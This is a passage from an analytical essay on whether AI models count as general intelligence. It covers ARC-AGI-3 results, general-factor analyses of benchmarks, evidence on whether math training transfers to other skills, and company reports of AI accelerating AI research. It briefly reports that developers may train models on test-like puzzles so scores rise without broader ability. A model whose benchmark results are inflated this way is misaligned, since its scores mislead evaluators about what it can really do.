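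OpenAI used the published records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring method makes a figure well below 100% very likely. Astra's 62.7% came from private games, which ARC Prize made harder for people too. So Astra probably beat the average tester even with the standard harness, although its score looks far below human level when compared with the claim that "humans can solve 100%".

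With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Astra would still lag behind humans if ARC Prize had counted cost, but it chose to count actions because they measure how much experience a player needs.

#### What ARC Prize and OpenAI concluded

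OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, citing its 99.9% result. ARC Prize described Astra as meaningful progress toward generalization but did not claim it was AGI. ARC Prize also points out that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real situations are often open-ended.

In March, ARC Prize refused to use any harness for official scores, because it thought a future AGI would not need help designed for a particular task. It now publishes results from both a standard harness and one with OpenAI's memory features. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it gives every company's model the same conditions. The one with OpenAI's memory features is better for judging what users get, since those features are part of ChatGPT and OpenAI did not design them for these games.

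The 99.9% score is more relevant to breadth. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning makes the comparison with people unfair. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like saying a calculator makes its owner more intelligent.

Even the higher score doesn't measure the largest gap described in the last section, because most of the games take people just a few minutes. Astra only has to remember what it learns until the end of a game, which is much easier than getting better at a job over several months.

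### Published tests attract effort

Once a test becomes well known for being hard for AI, people start working on it. Scores on the first ARC-AGI test stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In 2024, a $600,000 prize for passing 85% drew more than 1,430 teams, and scores rose quickly. The Decoder reported that ARC-AGI-3 came with $2 million in prize money.

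AI companies can also prepare for such a test without entering a competition. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program and train the model on the successful attempts. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the ARC puzzles' colour code, in which 3 means green, although the instructions never mentioned ARC or the code.

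ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. Scores on the public games are almost worthless as evidence of intelligence, since ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. On the private games, Banwait's system scored 16.53 under the competition's strict limits on computing, while an earlier prize-winner had scored 1.21. Banwait's system relied partly on software that finds symmetries and enclosed areas in the grids, which would be of little use for, say, understanding a conversation.

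It is harder to know how much preparation contributed to Astra's score. ARC Prize tests the model through OpenAI's servers, so it can't inspect the training data, and a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have an advantage even on private ones. A useful check is whether the model also improved on tests nobody was targeting. Astra still did badly on Humanity's Sixth Sense, so whatever it learned about coloured grids did not give it ordinary visual judgment. But that test measures a different ability, and Astra may still be much better than its predecessors at learning new rules in general.

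A rising score on a famous test is better evidence that developers can fix the weakness the test exposed than that the model has improved across many domains. Developers pay less attention to weaknesses that no famous test measures.

### DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage procedure that would avoid many of these problems.

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should focus on particular abilities and vary in format and difficulty. Developers should not have access to them beforehand, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
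2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. The evaluators plot the system's position among the human scores in each faculty, with a range of uncertainty for each position.

Presenting ARC-AGI-3 tasks in varied formats would have helped evaluators interpret failures. If a model does badly when it receives a grid as numbers but well when it sees the same grid as a picture, they know that its reasoning didn't cause the failure.

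The uncertainty in stage 3 has several sources. The tasks may be poor or too similar, they may not measure the intended faculty, and a model may answer the same question differently on different days. More tasks and repeated runs would reduce some of this uncertainty, but they can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. For example, testing a language model on a thousand strings of digits would give a very precise estimate of how well it copies text, even if the test was meant to measure something else.

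Nobody could carry out the whole procedure when Burnell and colleagues published it in March 2026. They judged the existing tests inadequate, and many of the better ones were public. Their paper shows profiles only for three hypothetical systems. They also say researchers still need to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

Google DeepMind has since released Humanity's First Exam, on which GPT-6.2 Astra did well. The exam tests elementary skills, mainly in perception, so a high score is weak evidence about the faculties that lack good tests, such as learning and social cognition.

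### Gaps that survive every reasonable choice

Although breadth is hard to measure, a gap in AI abilities is hard to dismiss if every serious list includes the ability, ordinary adults have it, and the gap appears on more than one kind of test and with the tools that models normally use. Similarly, people who disagree about how to rank cities by quality of life can still agree that one of them has no clean water. The weight given to an ability makes no difference unless it is zero, which amounts to taking the ability off the list.

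| Gap | On both lists of ten? | Do ordinary adults do better? | Does it persist across tests and harnesses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning lasting skills from experience | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone can tell |
| Quick judgments about everyday scenes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but its size varies a lot |
| Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game | Yes | No longer, on ARC-AGI-3 | No |
| Completing whole freelance projects | No | Probably not | Yes, compared with professionals |
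| Understanding other people, or one's own limits | Only partly | Unclear | Too few good tests |

The most robust gap is that models can't learn lasting skills from work, though good tests of this are scarce. The evidence comes mainly from the systems' design, which relies on fixed weights and saved notes. People who count a memory feature as part of the system will think the gap is smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues do, but they would still struggle to find a model that improves at a job the way a new employee does.

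AI models have become good at quick visual judgment, but no single figure shows how much they have improved. Astra was far behind people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, while its successor made few errors on Humanity's First Exam, but the scores can't be compared directly because the two tests use different questions.

Models fail freelance projects because their work is compared with that of specialists. Most adults could not produce an architect's drawings or an animated film either, so a model that can't do so may still match an educated adult. The same gap counts heavily against a model under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

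Premise 3 is therefore secure under definitions of AGI that require every human ability, since a single robust gap is enough to support it. It is less secure under definitions that require only most tasks or most valuable work, because it then depends on the number and size of the gaps, which the available tests measure poorly.

Even a robust gap can close quickly. In March 2026, learning the rules of unfamiliar games would have met all of these conditions. Both lists included this ability, the best model scored 0.5% while the average person would probably have scored dozens of times as much, and harnesses that worked on one game failed on others. Six months later, Astra had closed the gap.

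## Whether gains in mathematics and coding carry over to other abilities

Models that are good at mathematics are usually good at other things too. This may be because training on mathematics improves their other abilities, which is called transfer and would be evidence against premise 4. But a larger model trained on better data might also be better at mathematics, law and chemistry without any of these abilities helping the others. Test scores alone can't rule out this second explanation, which is compatible with premise 4. Models may also help to build better successors, but that is a separate question from transfer.

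### How researchers find a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column to the same average and spread, so that no test counts for more just because its scores vary more. Then they calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that a model's score on one test determines its score on the other, while 0 means that the first score does not help predict the second.

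In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were almost all positively correlated. He proposed that a single general ability explained these correlations. The statistical part of this idea is called a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

The usual way to find one is principal component analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, and this sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, and *r* is not negative, the first component accounts for this share of the total variation:

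share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

With four tests, the share is 92.5% if the correlation is 0.9 and 62.5% if it is 0.5. Four uncorrelated tests would still give 25%, so 60% is less impressive than it sounds.

Even a very large share doesn't show that models have one underlying ability. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations can arise if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests happen to share some of them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute likewise distinguishes a general factor that merely summarises AI models' scores from one that causes them.

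### General factors in language models

In the largest of these studies, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The 12 tests covered common sense, reading, mathematics, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

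The mathematics test, which covered statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics, had a correlation of 0.96 with this factor, the highest of the 12 tests. On this evidence, mathematics would have been the best choice for someone who could give a model only one test.

However, most of the models were small and weak. On average they solved only 18% of a set of grade-school word problems. The study therefore shows that mathematics and other abilities rose together far below expert level, while premise 4 is about what happens above it. The tests also didn't cover spatial ability, which is why Ilić and Gignac did not call their factor "artificial general intelligence".

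Correlations also depend on how precise the tests are. The lowest in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, whereas the statistics and algebra set had a correlation of 0.86 with questions about health. The two elementary sets had only 51 and 41 questions, and short tests give noisy scores, so their low correlation is not good evidence that they measure unrelated abilities.

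Two other analyses show how much the result varies. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found a strong first component, a second that emphasised mathematics and coding, and a third that mainly reflected programming. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of tests and found a weaker first component.

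| Study | What the tests covered | Share of variation in the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | General knowledge, science, mathematics, coding | 90% |
| *Observational Scaling Laws* | General knowledge, common sense, mathematics, coding, truthfulness, several languages | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | Common sense, reading, specialist knowledge, mathematics | 66% |
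| Epoch AI | Mathematics, coding, science, computer use, video and others | About half |

The studies use different methods and models, so the table can't show exactly why the shares differ. But the general factor would plausibly look weaker once the tests included operating a computer and understanding video, because tests that only involve reading a question and writing an answer miss many of the ways in which models' abilities can be uneven.

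Some researchers find no single dominant factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) describes three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. They account for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. This doesn't directly contradict the other studies, because statisticians can often describe the same correlations as either one broad factor or several narrower, overlapping ones.

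The second dimension in Epoch AI's analysis is particularly relevant to coding. It gives positive weight to tests of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to video understanding and FrontierMath Tier 4. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was at the low end.

Anthropic concentrated on models that write software, and these models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics, as they should have been if coding skill transferred strongly to mathematics. Epoch AI is cautious about this because the second dimension was only borderline statistically significant. The gap may also be closing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, unlike earlier models, were within a point of their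 expected level in mathematics. Mathematics and vision fall at the same end of the second dimension, so it is not evidence of a trade-off between them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the general dimension to compare models that have taken different tests. The statistical method behind its Capabilities Index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, places the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test on a single scale. Let *C* be a model's capability, *D* a test's difficulty and *a* how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. The curve for each test then has the form

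expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

The method finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores together. If a weak model and a strong one have no test in common, the method can still compare them through other models that took some of each one's tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The formula also shows why a saturated test is nearly useless for ranking new models. When a model's expected score is *s*, a small increase in capability raises that score by *a* × *s* × (1 − *s*) per point of capability, which is greatest when *s* is 50%. At GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the same increase raises the expected score by less than a tenth as much. A much better model could score only slightly higher, so scores on such a test cannot predict how new models will differ in any other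 ability.

Rising scores on the index are weak evidence of transfer, because mathematics and coding are a large part of what it measures. Of the 12 tests with the most weight in Epoch AI's first component, at least six test one or the other. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, while Epoch AI gives 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Developers trained reasoning models heavily on mathematics and code, which may have improved their other abilities. But reasoning models also use more computing to answer each question, which could help in many domains whatever their training.

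Comparing the mathematics index with the general one doesn't settle whether gains in mathematics carry over, either. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model that scores 160 overall, so its other results must be weaker. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method rescales every domain to the same level as the general index. Even if mathematics had improved twice as fast as everything else, the two indices could still rise together.

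The size of each step on the index depends on the assumptions in its statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The index is good evidence that one model does better than another across many tests, but it doesn't measure distance to AGI.

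### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves open

A correlation of 0.8 between two abilities is high, but it allows more unevenness than most people expect. Suppose models average 50 on both a mathematics test and a contract-drafting test, with a standard deviation of 20 on each. If a new model scores 70 in mathematics, one standard deviation above average, the best prediction for its contract-drafting score is 0.8 standard deviations above average, or 66.

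The remaining uncertainty is the original spread multiplied by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the standard deviation falls only from 20 to 12. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of models with this mathematics score will get between 42 and 90 for contracts, which ranges from below average to excellent.

Real correlations between different kinds of test are often lower. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories and 0.79 between tests from the same category. These are rank correlations, but if the same formula roughly applies, a correlation of 0.68 leaves 73% of the original spread.

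Even these figures overstate how well a score predicts differences between the newest models. Epoch AI notes that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test will rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Two tests may rank the newest models differently, but a sample spanning six years partly hides those differences.

In the invented example, suppose an analyst looks only at models whose mathematics scores have a fraction *u* of the original spread. If the relationship between the two abilities stays the same, the correlation becomes 0.8*u* / √(0.36 + 0.64*u*²).

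| Spread of mathematics scores | Correlation with contracts |
|---|---|
| As in the full sample | 0.80 |
| Half as large | 0.55 |
| A quarter as large | 0.32 |
| Zero, because every model has full marks | Undefined |

A strong correlation across the whole history of language models is therefore compatible with a weak one among current models.

### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer grouped models by period and calculated the first component separately for each period. One set of four tests covered general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, contest mathematics and short programs. A second set added graduate-level science questions.

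| Period | Share on four tests | Share on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

The fall from 92% to 64% is not reliable, because the last figure comes from only four models. If it were, it would suggest that reasoning models had weakened the link between mathematics and other abilities, roughly as premise 4 implies. But four models can't differ in many independent ways, so even random scores for them on four tests would typically give a first component of around 60%. Krakauer accepts that the data are too few to confirm a second factor in this period.

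The fall from 92% to 77% is better supported, though seven models in each period is still a small sample. Reasoning models can't have caused it, because the first ones came out later. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies taking different approaches, such as specialising some models in code. Saturation is another possible explanation. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach full marks on the easier tests, the score differences that produce a correlation shrink.

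Krakauer also argues that models gain in one ability at the expense of others, but the evidence he gives is mostly a result of arithmetic. When he subtracts the general factor, 7 of the 10 correlations between the five tests become negative, with an average of −0.24. The five tests have almost equal weights in the general factor, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. If some are positive, others must be negative, and with five tests this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

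Among the remaining correlations, contest mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and grade-school mathematics with writing short programs (0.53). So mathematics may not be a single ability in these models. Solving hard problems in one subject seems to have more in common with solving them in another than with routine calculation.

### Shared causes

AI models that are good at mathematics may also tend to be good at many other things, because a company with a lot of money and computing power can improve them all. Each improvement may need its own work, so making a model better at mathematics would not necessarily make it better at anything else.

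The data show several shared causes. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each test. When he removed this trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, so general improvement over time is only part of the explanation. Models released at the same time still differ in size, data and budget, which could contribute to the remaining correlations.

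Exposure to the material during training is another shared cause. A model trained on more of the internet will have been trained on more mathematics problems and more legal questions. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that a test score always reflects both a system's capacity and its training data. Nobody outside the companies can separate the two, because the training data are secret.

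Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs completely separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of it. Both worlds would produce much the same scores.

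The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was superhuman at the game and could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI considers Claude's distinctive profile slight evidence that current models are closer to the contingent world. If so, AI could keep improving at almost everything, but only while companies could afford each improvement.

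### Experiments on transfer

To find out whether mathematics training itself improves other abilities, researchers have to train a model on mathematics alone, as Huan and colleagues did in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most models that had become good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in the other areas.

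This comparison could not show why, because the models differed in many ways. So Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts.

Models trained by reinforcement generally carried their gains over to other domains, while models trained by imitation often lost some of their general abilities. Huan and colleagues also compared the models' internal states and word choices before and after training, and found that imitation had changed both substantially while reinforcement had left most of the original structure in place. This makes sense because someone else's worked solution may contain steps that the model would almost never have taken, whereas reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own habits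 more common.

These experiments are the best evidence against premise 4, since the training data contained only mathematics. The favourable result is also the more relevant one, because leading companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning for mathematics and code. If a model learns to check its steps and abandon an approach that isn't working, it could well use those habits on a scientific question.

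But the experiments used a fairly small model whose mathematics had plenty of room to improve, whereas Premise 4 concerns gains beyond expert level, where a model presumably checks its steps well already. What it learns next may be more specialised, such as a technique for bounding the zeros of the zeta function, which would be much less useful for reviewing a contract. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody has run the same experiment on a model at Astra's level.

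The tasks were also fairly close to mathematics. Science questions, coding and planning depend on careful reasoning in text, and none tests quick visual judgment or lasting learning, the two most robust gaps in current models. Astra's mathematics training may have helped a little on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where it beat the other models, but it clearly left Astra's everyday vision far below its mathematics.

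Transfer to lasting learning is even harder, because better reasoning may improve a model's notes but doesn't change its fixed weights. Premise 4 is therefore probably false for reasoning in text and close to true for the abilities models most obviously lack.

### Verifiability and general methods

Andrej Karpathy thinks mathematics and coding improved so much faster than other domains because a program can check the model's attempts. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he contrasts OpenAI's coding agent, which could spend an hour reorganising an entire codebase, with the company's free voice assistant, which stumbled over silly questions. He thinks people who know only one of these products talk past people who know the other.

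If AI progress depends on whether a program can reliably check the work, further gains in mathematics are weak evidence of gains in writing or consulting, where no program can. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) makes part of this argument precise. A proof checker always gives the same verdict on the same formal proof. Two people marking the same essay may disagree, and one person may give it a different mark next week. Training on essays therefore has a source of noise that training on formal proofs doesn't have.

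Two OpenAI researchers, Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, are more hopeful. According to Developments Today's *Math is becoming the proving ground for advanced AI*, they said on OpenAI's podcast that the training methods behind the company's mathematical results were not specific to mathematics. Bubeck argued that a long proof requires a model to stay consistent, find its own errors and revise its reasoning, and that other sciences need the same abilities. He compared this to teaching children mathematics, which trains them to think in a structured way even though most will never be mathematicians.

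Ryu's own example only partly supports this. He had spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old problem about an optimisation method, then solved it with ChatGPT in about 12 hours over three evenings. But he caught the model's mistakes and steered it toward better ideas, so the model still partly lacked the ability to find its own errors, an ability Bubeck considers transferable. Later models have solved open problems without such help, so this example is better evidence about the model Ryu used than about current ones.

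Transfer means that skills learned in mathematics carry over to biology. A separate claim is that the same training method would work if a company applied it to biology. The method would then be a shared cause of gains in both subjects, because the model would still need biological problems, a way of marking the answers and a lot of computing. A general method might let companies improve many domains in turn, even if mathematics training didn't help with any of them.

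How far reinforcement learning extends beyond mathematics and coding depends on how answers are graded. In 2025 The Decoder reported rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would make reinforcement learning work in every domain, but nothing concrete had appeared by the time of its later article. Still, the results on persuasion suggest that verifiability doesn't set a firm limit on what models can learn.

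### Can coding stand in for other skills?

Some people think coding is a special case because a computer can in principle run a program for any well-defined task, so a model that could write every program would seem to need no other skill. Chojecki offers what looks like a mathematical proof of a similar claim. His theorem is that tests built from mathematics and coding tasks can approximate any other test as closely as one likes, and that coding tasks alone are enough.

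A poetry competition in which judges score each poem from 0 to 1 helps illustrate the proof.

1. Assume that almost everything the competing models might write appears on some finite list. This is reasonable if there is a limit on length.
2. For each poem on the list, define a coding problem: submit text that exactly matches this poem. A program checks the match and returns 1 or 0.
3. Multiply each of these results by the judges' score for that poem, and add them all up.

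In symbols, if *f* is the judges' scoring rule and *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ are the poems on the list, the new rule is

*g*(*w*) = *f*(*w*₁) × [*w* = *w*₁] + … + *f*(*w*ₙ) × [*w* = *w*ₙ],

where each bracket equals 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. The new rule gives every poem on the list the same score as the judges did. The average scores can differ only because of poems that are not on the list, and a longer list makes the difference as small as anyone wants. To extend this to a test with many tasks, Chojecki also assumes that small changes in the scores on individual tasks cause only small changes in the overall result.

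The theorem is correct on these assumptions, but it has very little to do with coding as a skill. The models in the example still have to write poems. Chojecki replaces only the scoring rule, and the new "coding problems" are comparisons between pieces of text. A model that writes excellent software but terrible poetry would score just as badly as before.

No one could build the new test either. If a poem has 20 words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, the complete list contains 10⁸⁰ poems, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Someone would have to know the judges' score for each poem, which requires the judgment that coding was supposed to replace.

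Chojecki also shows that mathematics alone is not universal in this sense. A proof checker gives zero to everything that isn't a proof, so it gives good and bad poems the same score. He nevertheless hopes that compact sets of coding tasks could eventually replace much of the varied material on which companies train models. That may be possible, but the theorem doesn't support this claim about transfer. It shows that one scoring rule can imitate another, not that practice on ordinary programming problems makes a model better at anything else.

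Coding does help in a more practical way, because a model can write programs for tasks it does badly on its own. For example, it can count the letters in a word with one line of code. Krakauer argues that testing models without such tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write anything down.

Writing a program works best when the model can specify exactly what the program should do and can get the information it needs. Both conditions hold for sorting a million addresses, but not for recognising immune cells on one laboratory's slides, an example from Dwarkesh Patel. A model could easily write software to train an image classifier, but the laboratory's biologist would still have to supply labelled slides, and the model would have to find out which cases she considered ambiguous.

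A program also can't make up for a mistake about what the problem is. The chatbots that told the engineer to walk to the repair shop overlooked that his car had to get there, which better arithmetic wouldn't have fixed. A model that makes this mistake can write a flawless program to compare walking and driving times and still recommend walking.

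## Whether better coding and mathematics speed up AI research itself

The objection from means is that a model can help build a better successor. It is the strongest objection to premise 4 because it doesn't depend on skills transferring within a single model. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" separately from AGI, and if it came first, a system that was not yet AGI could build one that was.

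### From better code to broader models

The objection relies on a chain with three links.

1. Better coding lets researchers build and run experiments faster.
2. Faster experiments produce better training methods sooner.
3. Better methods raise the domains that lag, as well as those that are already strong.

Suppose a team wants its next model to read clock faces. Someone has to write a program that draws millions of clocks, train several small models on different mixtures of pictures, and compare the results. A coding model might write the program in an hour instead of a 40-hour week. But the training runs would take as long as before, and someone would still have to notice problems, such as the models failing on clocks without numerals. The team would probably get its better model sooner, but the whole project would speed up by much less than a factor of 40.

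The gains could be large because algorithms already improve quickly. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending on hardware, and algorithms that need a third as much computing for the same result. Together these increase "effective compute" by a factor of about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. If research on algorithms went twice as fast and nothing else got in the way, the yearly gain from algorithms would be a factor of 9 instead of 3, and effective compute would grow by a factor of about 34.

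Better AI could then speed up the research again. In theory, this loop can keep raising the growth rate, though Genewein and colleagues expect practical limits to slow the loop eventually and say that nobody knows when. Effective compute is also a measure of resources, so ten times as much doesn't ensure that a model will learn from its work if nobody knows how to build one that does.

Coding has a clearer role than mathematics in speeding up AI research. Most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes, and researchers usually learn whether such a change works by trying it. The ability to prove theorems about the zeros of the zeta function gives a model no obvious advantage at that. Mathematics could matter more if the next advance needs new theory, but the evidence AI companies have published is mainly about code and experiments.

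### What the companies report

AI companies know their own work best, but they also have an interest in how fast it appears to go. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality.

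Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams in March how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. There is good reason to discount such answers. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that programmers in a METR trial from early 2025 thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of this kind, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence. But METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

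In September, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI role) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, meaning AI did at least large pieces of the work under close direction, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, so they are hard for outsiders to check.

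The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). The real figure could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervising it takes time.

Anthropic's estimate of the overall effect was more modest than its figures for code. In April 2026 it said AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress. It said the acceleration came mostly from carrying out engineering and less from research judgment. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind this estimate, and Claude's share of the work has grown a lot since.

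OpenAI says it reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" in September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human research staff. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

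The agents still need a lot of help. Over the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so better coding doesn't explain the whole increase.

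OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at delegated work more often in July than in January. But in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because researchers choose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed over the year.

### Research with and without a score

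Anthropic's most impressive research results come from problems with a fixed scoring method. In one test, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing every check. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

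In a less narrow project, Claude agents looked for ways in which a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

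In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a rule. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed in character. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, processors for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agents' version as they would a conference submission.

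The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, but the engineering went very well. The agents debugged crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents with almost no human help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' main problem was deciding what to do. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when none worked, concluded that the model's internal workings contained no useful signal. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, for many of the same reasons that the human experts later gave, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both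 agents stopped before spending half of their budget for model use.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They had also spent months answering the same questions their own way, which could have made them less open to other approaches. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the leading companies' progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving a known score, the agents' success at engineering matters more than the rejections.

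### What a bottleneck does to the gain

When one part of a process gets faster, the parts that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff now produce code faster than people can review it.

Economists have a formula for how much such limits matter. Let *c* be the amount of coding that researchers get done and *o* the amount of everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Both equal 1 before AI arrives. If they have equal weight, research output *Y* is

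*Y* = (½*c*^*ρ* + ½*o*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is low, more of one input is little use without more of the other, as with left and right shoes, one of Kwa's examples. Inputs with a high *σ* can readily replace each other, as butter and margarine do.

If coding becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, an elasticity of 0.5 (*ρ* = −1) gives an output of 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the original level. An elasticity of 2 (*ρ* = 0.5) gives (½√10 + ½)², or about 4.3 times the original level. The same improvement in coding therefore leads to more than twice as much output if coding can easily replace other research work.

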